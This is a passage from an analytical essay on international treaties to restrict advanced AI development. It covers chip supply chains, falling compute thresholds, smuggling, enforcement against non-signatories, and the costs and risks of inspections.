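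The supply of chips is concentrated enough to make this plausible. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design nearly all the advanced ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the fast memory the chips need. The MIRI team thinks no outsider could reproduce this supply chain if the United States, China and their close allies were all in the coalition, and existing chips would gradually wear out.

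### Doing more with fewer chips

As methods improve, it takes fewer operations to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would move it from the banned range into the range that needs no approval. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the number falls about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years.

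Small clusters would become dangerous in the same way. Sixteen H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second but running at half capacity, would need about four years to complete 10²⁴ operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result in just over five months.

This is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips, and lets its technical body lower the limits quickly. But the restrictions wouldn't bind an outsider's researchers. The MIRI team expects that an outsider with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better methods. That is plausible for steady progress, which depends partly on large experiments, but less so if there is a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary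 progress, and the next such invention might come with little warning.

Smuggling is a more familiar problem. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024. A thousand H100s running at half capacity would pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks, but they would need more than six years for a training run a hundred times as large. Imperfect controls can therefore keep an outsider well behind the leaders, even if they can't keep it below the limit set for signatories.

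A coalition that included China would also face less smuggling than the United States does now, because the main buyer of smuggled chips would be a member. The same controls would be much weaker if China stayed out, because it already has large numbers of chips, is trying to build its own supply chain, and could rent more computing power abroad. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack the country that designs most of the chips. Input denial is therefore most useful against the outsiders that currently matter least. This is a reason to get the two leading powers to sign first, but input denial would help little if one of them refused.

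### When enforcement looks like an attack

The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, but neither is encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Enforcement can also push a wavering signatory to leave a treaty. Repeated sabotage and later military attacks set back Iran's nuclear programme, but Iranian lawmakers now give the attacks as a reason for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

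The two cases also differ legally, because Iran accepted duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while a state that never signs an AI agreement has accepted none. The signatories may refuse to sell it chips, but a treaty among themselves gives them no right to destroy its data centres. The outsider would probably regard such an attack as an act of war, and a nuclear-armed state could retaliate.

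If the threat works, the signatories don't have to attack. It can work only if the outsider believes that the signatories would rather go to war than let its project succeed, and if the signatories agree on when to act. A government that sees only a small danger from superintelligence will be reluctant to risk a war over it. The threat may also lead an outsider to hide its project or finish it faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

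### A treaty that stops only when it must

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less demanding treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit systems trained with more than a set number of operations, at intervals during their development. Development would continue unless an institute found that a system posed an unacceptable risk, in which case the institute's government would have to ensure a pause. Unlike some other proposals, this one would not exempt an international laboratory. The institutes would set the threshold; other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations.

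This conditional treaty weakens the first and fourth premises. Signatories give up little in ordinary times, so an outsider gains little on them and signatories have less reason to leave. MIRI's agreement reverses the burden of proof, with a ban that applies from the start and lasts until researchers can show that it is safe to go on.

The conditional treaty postpones its hardest moment, which would come when systems had become powerful enough to alarm the auditors and trigger a pause. An outsider close behind could then gain the most by carrying on. The signatories might also disagree about whether that moment had come. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, and the British institute has said that its tests can't certify that a system is safe. For security reasons, only a country's own institute may be able to test its most sensitive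 systems, so each government would have to trust a rival's institute to stop that rival's companies.

MIRI's agreement avoids this dispute by stopping early, but that requires signatories to give up more and makes it harder to persuade anyone to sign. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan that begins with transparency and builds up to the full ban. Both proposals depend on the United States and China joining. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty could not be effective without both countries.

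### Inspecting the signatories

Verification is meant to catch a signatory that races in secret, a problem that the six premises leave out. If inspectors discover the breach within the response window, the other signatories can react in time. But C is open about its plans, so inspections don't stop A and B from losing ground to it.

Inspections can still help indirectly by reassuring A that B is preparing against C rather than planning to break the treaty, and that B has not moved its research to C. Without inspections, even a large violation can stay hidden. The ban on biological weapons, which came into force in 1975, has no inspections, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme.

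Inspections also make a treaty more expensive to belong to. If they cost each signatory 1.2 a year in the three-state example, A and B, who got 1 each from their treaty, would lose 0.2 each and give it up. If C joined too, each of the three would get 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, find the same pattern more generally. Costly enforcement makes treaties worthwhile for fewer problems, but the treaties that do form have more members, because each member needs more benefit to cover the cost. Two states that could have kept a treaty on trust may therefore need the third to join once they insist on inspections.

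Inspections can also be dangerous to the state that admits them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also help an enemy attack. If any monitoring thorough enough to show compliance would make the state too vulnerable, the states arm, even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

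Iraq had particular reason to worry about the UN inspections, since American intelligence used them to gather information on its government. AI inspections could expose commercial secrets, the locations of a country's data centres and how well it protects them. The United States rejected a proposal to verify the biological weapons ban partly to protect companies' secrets.

An outsider probably makes this trade-off worse. If A opens its data centres to B, what B learns may reach C through spies or a later change of alliance, while C reveals nothing in return. A would then have to fear attack or theft by a state the treaty does not restrain. Aarne and Petrie envisage chips that report only whether a rule has been broken, which would reveal much less than a visit by inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need continuous physical access to the hardware until such chips are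 reliable.
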